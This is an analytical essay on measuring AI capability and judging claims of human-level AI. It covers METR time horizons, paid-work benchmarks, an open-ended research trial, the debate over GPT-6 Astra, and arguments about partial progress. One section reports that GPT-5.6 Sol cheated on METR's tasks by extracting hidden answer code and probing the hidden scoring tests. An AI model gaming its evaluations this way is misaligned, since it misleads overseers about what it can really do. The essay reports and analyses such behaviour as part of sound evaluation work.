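METR has tried to measure how long a piece of work an AI system can manage. It introduced its measure, the *time horizon*, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR first pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is usually the average time (strictly, the geometric mean) of the people who completed it. METR then runs a model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fits a curve that relates success to task length:

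chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The number β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the AI spends working. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

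METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and its 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. If the 50% horizon were exactly 16 hours, β would be about 0.84, and the model would succeed 90% of the time on tasks of about 1 hour 10 minutes and 99% of the time on tasks of about 4 minutes. The 16-hour figure is therefore much less impressive for someone who needs work done correctly nearly every time.

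The last two numbers are only illustrations. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more short tasks, and a few broken ones could change the result completely. There is some evidence that the curve has the wrong shape for short tasks. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes, while difficulty rose steadily at longer durations. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

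At the other end of the scale, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that the best models could not do. Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

METR (2026) caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On others, it submitted programs designed to reveal the hidden tests METR would use to score its work. Sol's time horizon depends almost entirely on how those runs are counted.

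| Model and treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating runs discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The upper end of the third interval is more than five years of full-time work because discarding the cheating runs left METR with no results for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. Based partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, it thought Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

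Counting cheating as failure is the most sensible choice for judging reliability. An employee who copies the answers has not done the work, even if they could have done it honestly. But 11.3 hours may then understate what Sol can do, because nobody knows how many of those tasks it would have completed without cheating.

### What a time horizon leaves out

METR says that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do everything a person can do in two hours. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, unlike most jobs. The model should be compared with a newly hired contractor who knows nothing about the project, since someone familiar with it might need much less time. METR also times only successful attempts, so a task's length doesn't show how often experts fail at it. A model that succeeds half the time on eight-hour tasks could be far behind the experts or not very far behind,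 depending on how often the experts succeed.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that these and other faults make the measure almost worthless. He notes that the tasks in METR's original study involved no other people or AI agents, rarely required using a limited resource sparingly, and seldom penalized mistakes. He also thinks that METR timed too few people and that its selection of them was biased. His objection to the tasks is more serious. If METR's experts were all twice as slow as typical ones, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the ranking of the models would stay the same. If real work is difficult for reasons that the tasks leave out, even perfectly timed tasks would be a poor guide to it.

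METR's own research supports part of this criticism. It found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended METR's method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. METR now expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing from usage data released by OpenAI and Google that horizons on real work inside those companies are far shorter than METR's. He used hardly any data from Anthropic, which had not published anything as detailed.

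*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes an update that METR released in November 2026, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Two tasks can't show how weak models are across all work that requires judgment, but the original time horizon omitted tasks of this kind.

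### Tests closer to paid work

Other researchers have started from work that people are paid to do. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed, in fields such as video production, architecture and game development. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. At the launch in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on six projects (2.5%).

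OpenAI's GDPval, from about the same time, gave a very different impression. It tests models on producing work from 44 occupations, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Professionals in the same occupation compared the AI's version with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied just under half the comparisons, and in December 2025 OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2.

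Most of the difference probably comes from the size of the jobs and the standard used to judge the work. The GDPval tasks came with clear instructions and the necessary files, and the model had one attempt to produce one product. The Remote Labor Index projects were often larger and had many parts that needed to fit together, and one bad part could make the whole delivery unacceptable. A win rate also doesn't show how bad the losses are. If an AI writes a better brief than a human does seven times in ten but invents a court case in one of the other three, a lawyer may reasonably prefer the human.

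Both tests leave out much of what fills a working week, such as talking to a client who changes their mind. Neither gives a normal human failure rate. The Remote Labor Index uses projects that freelancers had already completed, so it effectively assumes that people succeed every time. Both sets of scores are from 2025, before most of the models discussed here existed.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, includes some of the missing interruptions. Its 108 office and professional tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, an agent must file an expense claim by following a written policy and matching receipts with emails and bank records. A new email arrives partway through and changes what the agent should do. If the evidence conflicts, the agent is supposed to ask a simulated user instead of guessing.

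The best agent in the June 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.8, finished 20.6% of the tasks, at about $72 per task. The same model had scored 83.5% on a revised version of the original OSWorld, where the median task took people about two minutes. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 finished 20–24% of the new tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, and none that take more than 163 minutes. Their 50% horizons on this kind of work would therefore be under 45 minutes, while METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for the older Opus 4.6 on software tasks.

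Opus 4.8 also earned 54.8% of the available partial credit, which comes from about 27 checkpoints per task. If errors were independent and equally likely at each checkpoint, it would have to pass about 94% of checkpoints to finish 20.6% of tasks. Its actual rate was far lower, so its failures must be clustered, meaning it completed some tasks and missed large parts of others. This fits the benchmark's analysis of failures, in which agents handled individual clicks and commands well but lost track of requirements, missed new information and skipped checks. The agents analyzed spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes.

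*OSWorld 2.0* still leaves out a lot. The websites are copies, the user is another AI model, and each job ends after one assignment. Two people completed every task to check that it was possible, but the benchmark has no published failure rate for skilled workers. Without one, it is hard to say how much of the gap between 20.6% and 100% reflects a difference between the agents and people.

METR has also tried comparing what humans and AI achieve for the same money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the test, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that human contributors needed about $2,500 of work for each 1% gain in speed. It then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no gain beyond random noise. The best agent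 was cheaper than people only for budgets up to about $3,300. The test measures small improvements that a pass mark would miss, but it works only for jobs where everyone agrees on which number to improve.

### Research without an answer key

Much of the work that people find hardest has no answer key. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on work of this kind in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They chose two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. They gave each paper's central question to an AI agent and asked the researchers who wrote the paper to grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agents could not have memorized the findings or looked them up, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

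The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, extra computing power for experiments, and full web access. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty computing environments and produced complete papers. People stepped in to fix one software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing, but the agents did all the engineering themselves. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

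Both papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with sensible ideas, similar to those of the human researchers, but abandoned them after small and weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticized the papers, the agents added caveats and continued in the same direction. They also ignored a nine-page limit, which alone would have disqualified both papers.

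A fair objection is that few people could write a NeurIPS paper in six days. But both agents finished early and spent less than half their model budget, even though their own reviews still recommended rejection. A researcher short of time would probably have used the remaining time and budget. A better harness or model might get better results, although a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own harness, produced much the same failures.

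The grading is a greater weakness. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions themselves, so they may have been harder on a different approach. Conference reviewing is also unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Papers with scores as low as 1 and 2 are unlikely to be borderline cases, but two projects are too few to estimate how often agents would succeed.

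Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test on more papers with newer models. It would be a much better test of human-level ability if they gave some of the questions to researchers who had not worked on them, with the same six days and budget as the agents. Graders could then score all the papers without knowing which ones people wrote. If they rejected most of the human papers too, the agents' rejections would be much weaker evidence that agents fall short of human researchers.

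## Reaching a verdict when the tests disagree

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it scored close to 100% on ARC Prize's unfamiliar games in the more favorable of two setups. On the same day, it scored 61 points on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (Willison, 2026). Both results may be correct, so anyone judging whether Astra has human-level general intelligence needs a way to combine them.

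### Checklist, total or best explanation

A checklist requires a system to pass every item, like the separate minimum for each ability suggested earlier. This suits a claim about breadth, but a long list can wrongly exclude a system because of one badly made test, and a loose list passes almost any system. *AGI is Here*, a LessWrong post from February 2026, declared AGI on four criteria: thinking, planning, achieving goals, and being flexible enough to "meaningfully attempt" most human tasks. The last criterion requires only an attempt, and the author chose all four in 2026 by imagining which criteria would have been given in 2018. One commenter wanted a far stricter rule, under which a system is narrow if it fails even one computer task that a typical person can do. That rule would also classify most people as narrow, because most people fail at least one such task.

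A weighted total adds up the results, counting some more than others. One faulty test has little effect on the total, but the total can hide large changes and missing abilities. Astra scored eight times as high as Sol on the unfamiliar games in ARC Prize's Standard harness, yet the two tied on the Artificial Analysis index. This is partly because Astra did worse than Sol on some other tests, including customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

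The remaining method is inference to the best explanation. The evaluator asks which explanation of the system makes the whole pattern of results least surprising, much as a doctor reasons from symptoms to a disease. This method makes good use of failures and odd details, but it goes wrong when the evaluator leaves out a plausible explanation.

Suppose a new system excels at unfamiliar games but fails at ordinary office jobs, and an observer considers three explanations. The numbers in this example are invented.

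| Explanation | Probability before testing | Chance of success at the games | Probability after the games | Chance of failure at the jobs | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level general intelligence | 2% | 90% | 6% | 10% | 1% |
| Strong but uneven ability | 68% | 30% | 72% | 50% | 76% |
| Heavy practice on similar tests | 30% | 20% | 21% | 50% | 22% |

An observer who did not consider uneven ability, and divided their belief between the other two explanations in the same proportion, would put the probability of general intelligence at 23% after the games instead of 6%. In much of the public argument about AGI, people make this mistake by treating "human-level" and "just memorizing" as the only possibilities.

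The checklist and the search for the best explanation work well together. A list fixed in advance records what the claim requires, and comparing explanations for each pass helps determine whether it is genuine. A total score is more useful for choosing which model to buy.

### The case in *Nature*

The best-known argument that AGI has already arrived relies on accumulated evidence. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science, made it in a February 2026 comment in *Nature* titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*. They use a common informal definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. According to Johnson, writing for the University of California, they look for both breadth (ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language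 and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within each).

Chen and colleagues first remove requirements that they consider unfair. A machine needn't be perfect or able to do everything, because no person is. It also needn't work like a brain or surpass people. They then sort the evidence into three tiers. The Turing-test tier covers basic literacy and conversation, and in a 2025 study people judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. The expert tier includes gold-medal olympiad results and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries. They conclude that leading language models have reached the first two tiers, and they don't require the third because few people reach it.

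Much of the article answers objections, and *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion among philosophers at Daily Nous, quotes several of the answers. Language models don't set their own goals, but an oracle that spoke only when asked could still be intelligent. They invent facts, but people have false memories. They have no bodies, but Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. They need far more data than a child does, but a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took one year.

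The chess example is right about skill, but it depends on the premise that intelligence consists of skill. Chollet denies that premise, so the example won't persuade anyone who defines intelligence as efficient learning.

Most of the other answers are reasonable when taken one at a time. Some people can't move, some can't form new memories, and some rarely start anything unprompted, and none of these limitations need make a person unintelligent. But this doesn't show that a system with all of them at once is as capable as a person. Hawking could barely move, but he still remembered yesterday's conversations and chose what to work on.

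Daniel Story, one of the philosophers at Daily Nous, noticed that Chen and colleagues shift their definition of AGI. They define it by the tasks humans can do, but when critics point out that some of those tasks involve a body, Chen and colleagues call the objection biased toward humans. Story says a disembodied alien might well be intelligent and still not have AGI as they defined it. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) likewise objects that they switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI", and that human-level intelligence is such a mixture of abilities that their question can be answered both yes and no. That is true of the phrase "human-level intelligence", but "almost all cognitive tasks" is definite enough to test. Conversation and olympiad problems cover only a small share of those tasks.

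Chen and colleagues also point out that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than language models have already provided. The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied at Daily Nous that this isn't bias, because we know a great deal about people before they speak. Shoppers can recognize fruit at a glance, but they would have to look harder if convincing fakes were common. In Bayesian terms, the prior probability that an unfamiliar adult can do ordinary adult things is close to 1, so a short conversation is enough. An equally good conversation with a machine leaves open what else the machine can do.

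Maudlin goes further and says no output alone could convince him, because a big enough lookup table could produce the same output. He concedes that such a table might have to be larger than the visible universe, but he thinks language models prove that an unintelligent system of practical size can do nearly as well. Here he assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

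### The reply, and whether people would pass it

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to this argument briefly in *Nature* and then at greater length. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they say that success on benchmarks isn't the flexible competence that "AGI" originally meant. Benchmarks isolate narrow skills, and companies increasingly train their models on material that closely resembles the questions. In medical tests that the three cite, models stayed accurate without key inputs but became unstable after small changes. A model that answers correctly without the information needed to work out the answer is probably using a shortcut.

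Their most direct evidence is an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was mixed, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgment, while models tended to give confident ratings even when told the evidence was uncertain. Comparing only the final ratings would have missed this difference. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar weakness in models that pass psychological tests designed for people. Small changes can mislead these models, and what they write sometimes conflicts with what they do as agents.

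Other parts of the reply are weaker. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but that is a forecast, and even a true AGI might spread slowly through the economy. They also say that behavioral similarity alone gives no insight into whether the processes behind it support general intelligence. Yet they endorse Legg and Hutter's definition, which scores an agent only on the reward its behavior earns, and their own news experiment drew conclusions about judgment from what people and models wrote. Their evidence supports the more modest conclusion that evaluators should observe behavior in altered and uncertain situations as well as familiar ones.

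They are partly right that people have weakened the definition. The 2007 book that popularized the term emphasized learning to solve new problems, and a list of exam results is a much lower standard. But they treat economic definitions as a later redefinition, although Gubrud's 1997 definition already included the ability to replace human intelligence in practical operations.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues want systems to generalize reliably to new situations, resist systematic failure, pursue goals of their own and carry skills between fields without special tuning. If these were absolute requirements, no one would meet them all. People repeatedly fall for the same illusions, and most accountants could not practice law without years of retraining. Even a lenient requirement for lasting learning would exclude someone with Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that severely impairs the ability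 to form new memories. David Duffy, commenting at Daily Nous, compares language models to people with such deficits and doesn't think the deficits rule out general intelligence.

The standard is fairer if it is comparative, requiring a system to be about as robust and independent as a typical adult. Some people would still fail, so failing doesn't show that something has no intelligence, but the standard can still test whether a machine matches a typical adult. It also requires critics to measure people and machines on the same tasks, as the news experiment did.

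In *AI and the human mind*, another reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that engineers know language models work by predicting text, and that this explains their behavior without any need for intelligence. He would accept a claim of AGI only if the system's behavior couldn't be fully explained by its known mechanism. Nothing could meet that standard once its workings were fully understood, including people once neuroscientists fully understood the brain. Vannacci is right that evaluators should consider explanations other than intelligence, but "it predicts text" fits a model's successes and failures equally well, so it doesn't explain why Astra could learn games that Sol couldn't.

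### The claims of September 2026

At Astra's launch, Greg Brockman said people might later decide that AGI was created "about this time", perhaps with this model. In an interview he added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang wrote that AGI had arrived. He credited Astra and promised 400,000 more Nvidia chips, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

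Brockman made the claim as a personal opinion, with some hedging, while Huang stated it as fact. The AGI Society pointed out that neither named a definition or a test, and Roytburg notes that Huang didn't mention his billion-dollar-company test from March.

The AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, therefore made its own comparison on September 10 between Astra's published results and tests that researchers had proposed over the decades, from Turing's imitation game to Nilsson's employment test. OpenAI had reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. It also reported 72.6% on *OSWorld 2.0*'s office tasks and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows that span several applications. Many of the other proposed tests had no Astra result.

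The office score may be a huge advance, but the AGI Society doesn't specify whether it is the share of tasks finished or the partial credit earned. June's best agent finished 20.6% of tasks and scored 54.8% with partial credit. Astra's gain is therefore more than threefold if its score counts only finished tasks, but much smaller if it includes partial credit.

The AGI Society also declined to credit Astra with another model's work. A company's systems may together be able to do almost everything even if no single system can. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said a more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only helped to formalize and verify it. Outside mathematicians still had to check the proof.

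The same rule should apply to results from older models. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by creating something its designers can't account for, the AGI Society's table lists "Prior GPT evidence" instead of an Astra result. Newer models usually keep their predecessors' abilities, but Astra's lower scores on customer support and long documents show that they don't always, so it is safer to record both tests as not run.

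Some of the published scores also changed. Live Science reports that OpenAI lowered Astra's stated rate of invented facts from 4.2% to 2.0% after the launch, then changed it back. Artificial Analysis measured 51%, down from 92% for Sol. The gap between 4% and 51% is so large that the two tests probably define the rate very differently, but both found a large improvement. An early draft of OpenAI's announcement listed Astra's score on ARC Prize's games as 98.6%, and the published version listed 99.9%. Those figures match ARC Prize's results at two different effort settings, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the better one. Choosing the best of several runs makes little difference here, but it would matter a great deal if the score were near a pass mark.

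Together, these results fit strong but uneven ability better than human-level generality. Astra learned unfamiliar games more efficiently than most people and was excellent at mathematics, but its work in some practical areas got worse. Fried noted at the launch that it was not yet clear whether Astra could do advanced real-world work without critical errors. Practice on similar material may explain part of the improvement.

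The consultancy Forrester reached the opposite verdict with a checklist. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* applied criteria that Forrester had published a year earlier, in August 2025: learning new skills, building software tools, and collaborating with people and machines. Setting the criteria in advance was good practice. But Forrester says Astra has reached a stage of AGI that requires a system to be effective only "within a specific domain" and under close supervision, which most researchers would call narrow AI. That stage also includes carrying out related tasks over several days, and Forrester gives no evidence that Astra can do this.

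Skeptics can also judge too quickly. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said he would eat his hat if Astra could do every trivial thing an eight-year-old can. His prediction is testable, but an example would make it more useful. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney said she didn't believe Astra was AGI because there is no sufficiently stable definition to judge it by. But without such a definition, nobody can justify denying that Astra is AGI either.

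### Ten tasks and a threshold of eight

Marcus answered Huang with a much more specific test, which he had already bet on. In December 2024, he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, listed ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Brundage bet that AI would manage eight by the end of 2027. He gave odds of ten to one, which in an ordinary bet would make sense only for someone about 91% sure of winning.

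| Who might do it | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including when to laugh; understand a new novel; write biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without invented facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most capable people | Write Pulitzer-caliber books; write Oscar-caliber screenplays; make Nobel-caliber discoveries; convert written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

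Ten entirely separate systems would not count, but developers may adapt a system to each task with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide, with wide discretion. For the mathematical task, the two men proposed that a system should convert 20 out of 20 papers from different fields.

A person who could do everything in the first two rows would score six. The pass mark of eight requires at least two tasks from the last row, so almost no human would pass. Passing would therefore be strong evidence of AGI, but a score of six would be hardly any evidence against human-level ability. Roytburg wrongly describes the whole list as what a well-educated adult can do, and Forrester reasonably objects that several tasks look more like superintelligence.

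The four ordinary tasks are the most useful part of the list for judging a human-level claim. An evaluator should report them separately and try them on ordinary adults too. The obituary task seems closer to a professional journalist's standard than to an ordinary adult's.

No panel has ruled on Astra. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, a Physics Forums thread, gleem discusses Marcus's first reaction to the model. Marcus called it impressive and said he hoped to see it try the ten tasks. As far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of them. He called Astra's robustness the key question and complained that enthusiasts but not skeptics had received early access. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, he had previously forecast that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025.

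There is some indirect evidence on three of the bet's tasks. ARC Prize's games bear on the video-game task, but they are small puzzles, and the bet requires a system to master the basics of almost any new game. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof bears on the mathematical task, but it is a single proof and the task involves 20 papers. A legal software company praised Astra's legal work in OpenAI's own announcement, but the legal task forbids invented cases, and Astra still invents facts.

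### Who may decide

OpenAI and Microsoft once tried to settle the question by contract. The agreement they announced in October 2025 required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, a decision OpenAI's board could previously make itself. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI. Some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research would also end at that point, or in 2030 if that came first. The companies didn't announce who would sit on the panel or which definition of AGI it would use.

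The April 2026 revision separated the payments from technological progress, which removed the main financial reason to call on the panel. Neither company seems to have asked one to examine Astra. Brockman had given a personal opinion, not a formal declaration. Information Age reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term".

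A contract panel would have settled who owed money to whom, but scientists could still have disagreed with its verdict, because nobody has the authority to decide the scientific question for everyone else. A verdict deserves trust if other people can check and repeat the tests, no matter who issued it.

An evaluator's interests affect which definition and results they are likely to choose. Nvidia sells the chips that trained Astra, OpenAI sells access to the model, and Forrester sells planning advice to companies worried about AGI. Marcus has a public bet and a long record of skepticism to defend. None of this shows that any of them is wrong, but it is a reason to rely more on independently reproduced results.

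Financial markets provide useful evidence of what investors expect, and the economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that interest rates are the best place to look. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of expected economic growth should add about one point to real interest rates, and he saw little sign of such a rise after Astra's release. But investors may be wrong about the technology, or they may expect AGI to have little effect on growth for years.

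### A form for recording a verdict

A short written record makes it much harder to change the definition later or forget an unfavorable result. The example tests the demanding claim proposed earlier against the evidence on Astra from September 2026.

| Entry | Example: GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Definition | Scores above the median of a representative sample of adults in each of Google DeepMind's ten faculties, on private tasks, with the same tools and time limits |
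| Tests passed | No complete faculty. Matching human efficiency on ARC Prize's games supports parts of learning and reasoning |
| Tests failed | No complete faculty. Weaker customer support and long-document reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol are warning signs |
| Tests not run | A full comparison with a representative sample of adults in any of the ten faculties |
| Conditions | The games score used OpenAI's memory features; the score was much lower without them |
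| Evaluator's interest | ARC Prize is independent of OpenAI but promotes its own test; OpenAI reported most of the other scores and sells the model |
| Confidence | Less than 10% that the claim is true, as a rough judgment; a published profile of all ten faculties could change this greatly |

The row for tests not run is the easiest to leave out and often the most important. A missing result is neither a pass nor a failure, and the evaluator should not fill the gap with a high score from another test. The confidence entry should be a probability, so the evaluator can later check how often claims rated at 10% turned out to be true. If a new result comes in, the evaluator should add a dated entry and keep the old one.

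## Whether partial systems with new capabilities count as progress

In 2026, some months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Greg Brockman said of AGI, "I'd say I'm basically 70 to 80% there." The trade magazine R&D World took this as his estimate of how close AGI was, but he may have meant how convinced he was.

A claim that AGI is 75% finished could mean several things, because there are no plans listing the work that remains, as there are for a house. The percentage could be the share of people's tasks that a system can do, the share of the necessary parts that someone has built, or the share of the total effort already spent. If a system can do 75% of the tasks but the rest depend on an idea nobody has had yet, most of the effort could still lie ahead.

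In the same interview, Brockman said that new models had gone from doing about 20% of "your tasks" to about 80%. Those figures depend heavily on whose tasks he meant, and they are more believable for a programmer than for a nurse.

He also expected AGI "within the next couple years", but by September he said he personally thought OpenAI had reached it. Perhaps the last quarter of the distance took only a few months, or he may have changed his mind about what AGI requires. Nobody can tell which, because he never said what 100% would be.

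A partial system can count as progress even when nobody can say what percentage of the way to human-level AI it represents. Progress is hard to judge because an early success may not lead to further advances, and a project with the right approach may produce few results for years.

### The first-step fallacy and Papert's reply

In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel accused AI researchers of a "first step fallacy", the assumption that after a successful first step toward a goal, more steps of the same kind will reach it. A method can bring researchers closer to a goal without being able to reach it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made this argument a lasting part of his criticism of AI.

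Bar-Hillel's best-known example from machine translation is the sentence "The box was in the pen." A reader who knows the sizes of things understands that the pen is a child's playpen. A program that translated most sentences correctly using grammar and a dictionary would still fail on this one, even with a bigger dictionary.

In the mid-1960s Dreyfus also made the factual claim that AI had stagnated after its early successes and was already close to the limit of what digital computers could do. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, asked how Dreyfus had measured the stagnation and pointed out that most of his examples came from a 1963 anthology of the field's earliest work. Dreyfus had also written that no chess program could play even amateur chess, but he lost to a new program by Richard Greenblatt in a game that Papert arranged.

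Papert's more interesting argument was that a machine's performance can be a poor guide to how much its builders have learned. Dreyfus had mocked a robot that took minutes to pick up a block. Its designers had chosen a slow electronic eye because it was easier to program, and they cut the time to a tenth while Dreyfus's article was in press. The Wright brothers' first flight lasted twelve seconds, but they had found that an airplane should be unstable enough for a pilot to control it. Greenblatt's comparable achievement was to write a program that its programmers could easily understand and change. As a field matures, more researchers work on specialized problems like these, and an outsider who looks only for finished machines may think the field has stalled.

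Papert also separated four kinds of barrier: things no finite machine can do, gaps in theory, lack of money, and a shortage of talented people. When a small program fails on a small computer, the failure doesn't show which barrier it has hit. He asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do better.

Papert was right about chess, but later events partly support both sides on the larger question. Deep Blue became superhuman at chess without getting any closer to general intelligence, as Bar-Hillel's warning would lead one to expect. Language models now easily understand sentences like the one about the pen, and they run on digital computers, although Dreyfus had said that significant developments in such areas must await an entirely different kind of machine. But researchers did not create these models by adding rules to the translation programs of 1960.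 The early successes were poor evidence that those methods would reach the goal, and the early failures were equally poor evidence that no method could.

Papert's reply therefore refutes the claim of stagnation but does not answer the objection based on the first-step fallacy. That objection shows only that the last step may be out of reach. Anyone who raises it against every new result will reject real advances as readily as false ones, and Papert complained of critics who could always demand one more proof.

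### When a partial system looks like a failure

In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) suspected that general intelligence depends on many parts working closely together, which they called *cognitive synergy*. In their illustration, a system with all ten of its necessary parts has human-level intelligence, one with eight is badly impaired, and one with six or seven can hardly do anything.

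They attached no performance figures to this, but a simple rule shows how it might work. Suppose each missing part halves the system's performance.

| Parts in place | Performance | Gain from adding the next part |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 3 points |
| 6 | 6% | 6 points |
| 7 | 12.5% | 12.5 points |
| 8 | 25% | 25 points |
| 9 | 50% | 50 points |
| 10 | 100% | None left to add |

A team that had built eight of a system's ten parts could truthfully call it 80% complete, even though it performed at 25%. Half of the final performance would come from the tenth part. A rival's simple program written for one test could score 30%, beating the eight-part system on that test but being useless for anything else.

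Goertzel and Wigmore thought this would happen on practically any test, because they had found that a part designed to work with many others is harder to build than one designed to work alone. They worked on OpenCog, a design that combines several kinds of memory, each with its own way of learning. Preparing a method for close integration with the rest of OpenCog usually took more work than preparing a similar method for use by itself.

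If they are right, a low score is weak evidence about whether a project is on the right path. They concluded that developers of AGI "shouldn't worry all that much" about producing impressive results along the way.

But any project could use this argument to excuse low scores forever. A hopeless project that has built six of its ten planned parts, all useless, also scores badly, and its leaders can say they are waiting for the other four. In Bayesian terms, if a low score is about equally likely whether a project is on the right path or the wrong one, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The low score then doesn't count against the project, but the project still has no evidence in its favor.

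Goertzel and Wigmore anticipated the suspicion that they wanted to avoid testing their software. They wrote that they did not, and that they would celebrate if anyone found a convincing measure of partial progress. In the comments under the article, Goertzel added that people who accept a particular design can measure progress within it. He thought it was hard to find a measure based purely on what a system accomplishes that would convince someone who doubted the design.

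He then proposed such a measure, in which examiners would give systems a wide variety of unannounced tasks and watch them learn. He predicted that most AGI programs would do very badly until they reached a critical level of completeness, then improve in one large jump, and then progress steadily. This prediction strengthens the argument considerably because it could turn out false. But it has no date, so a project could wait indefinitely for its jump.

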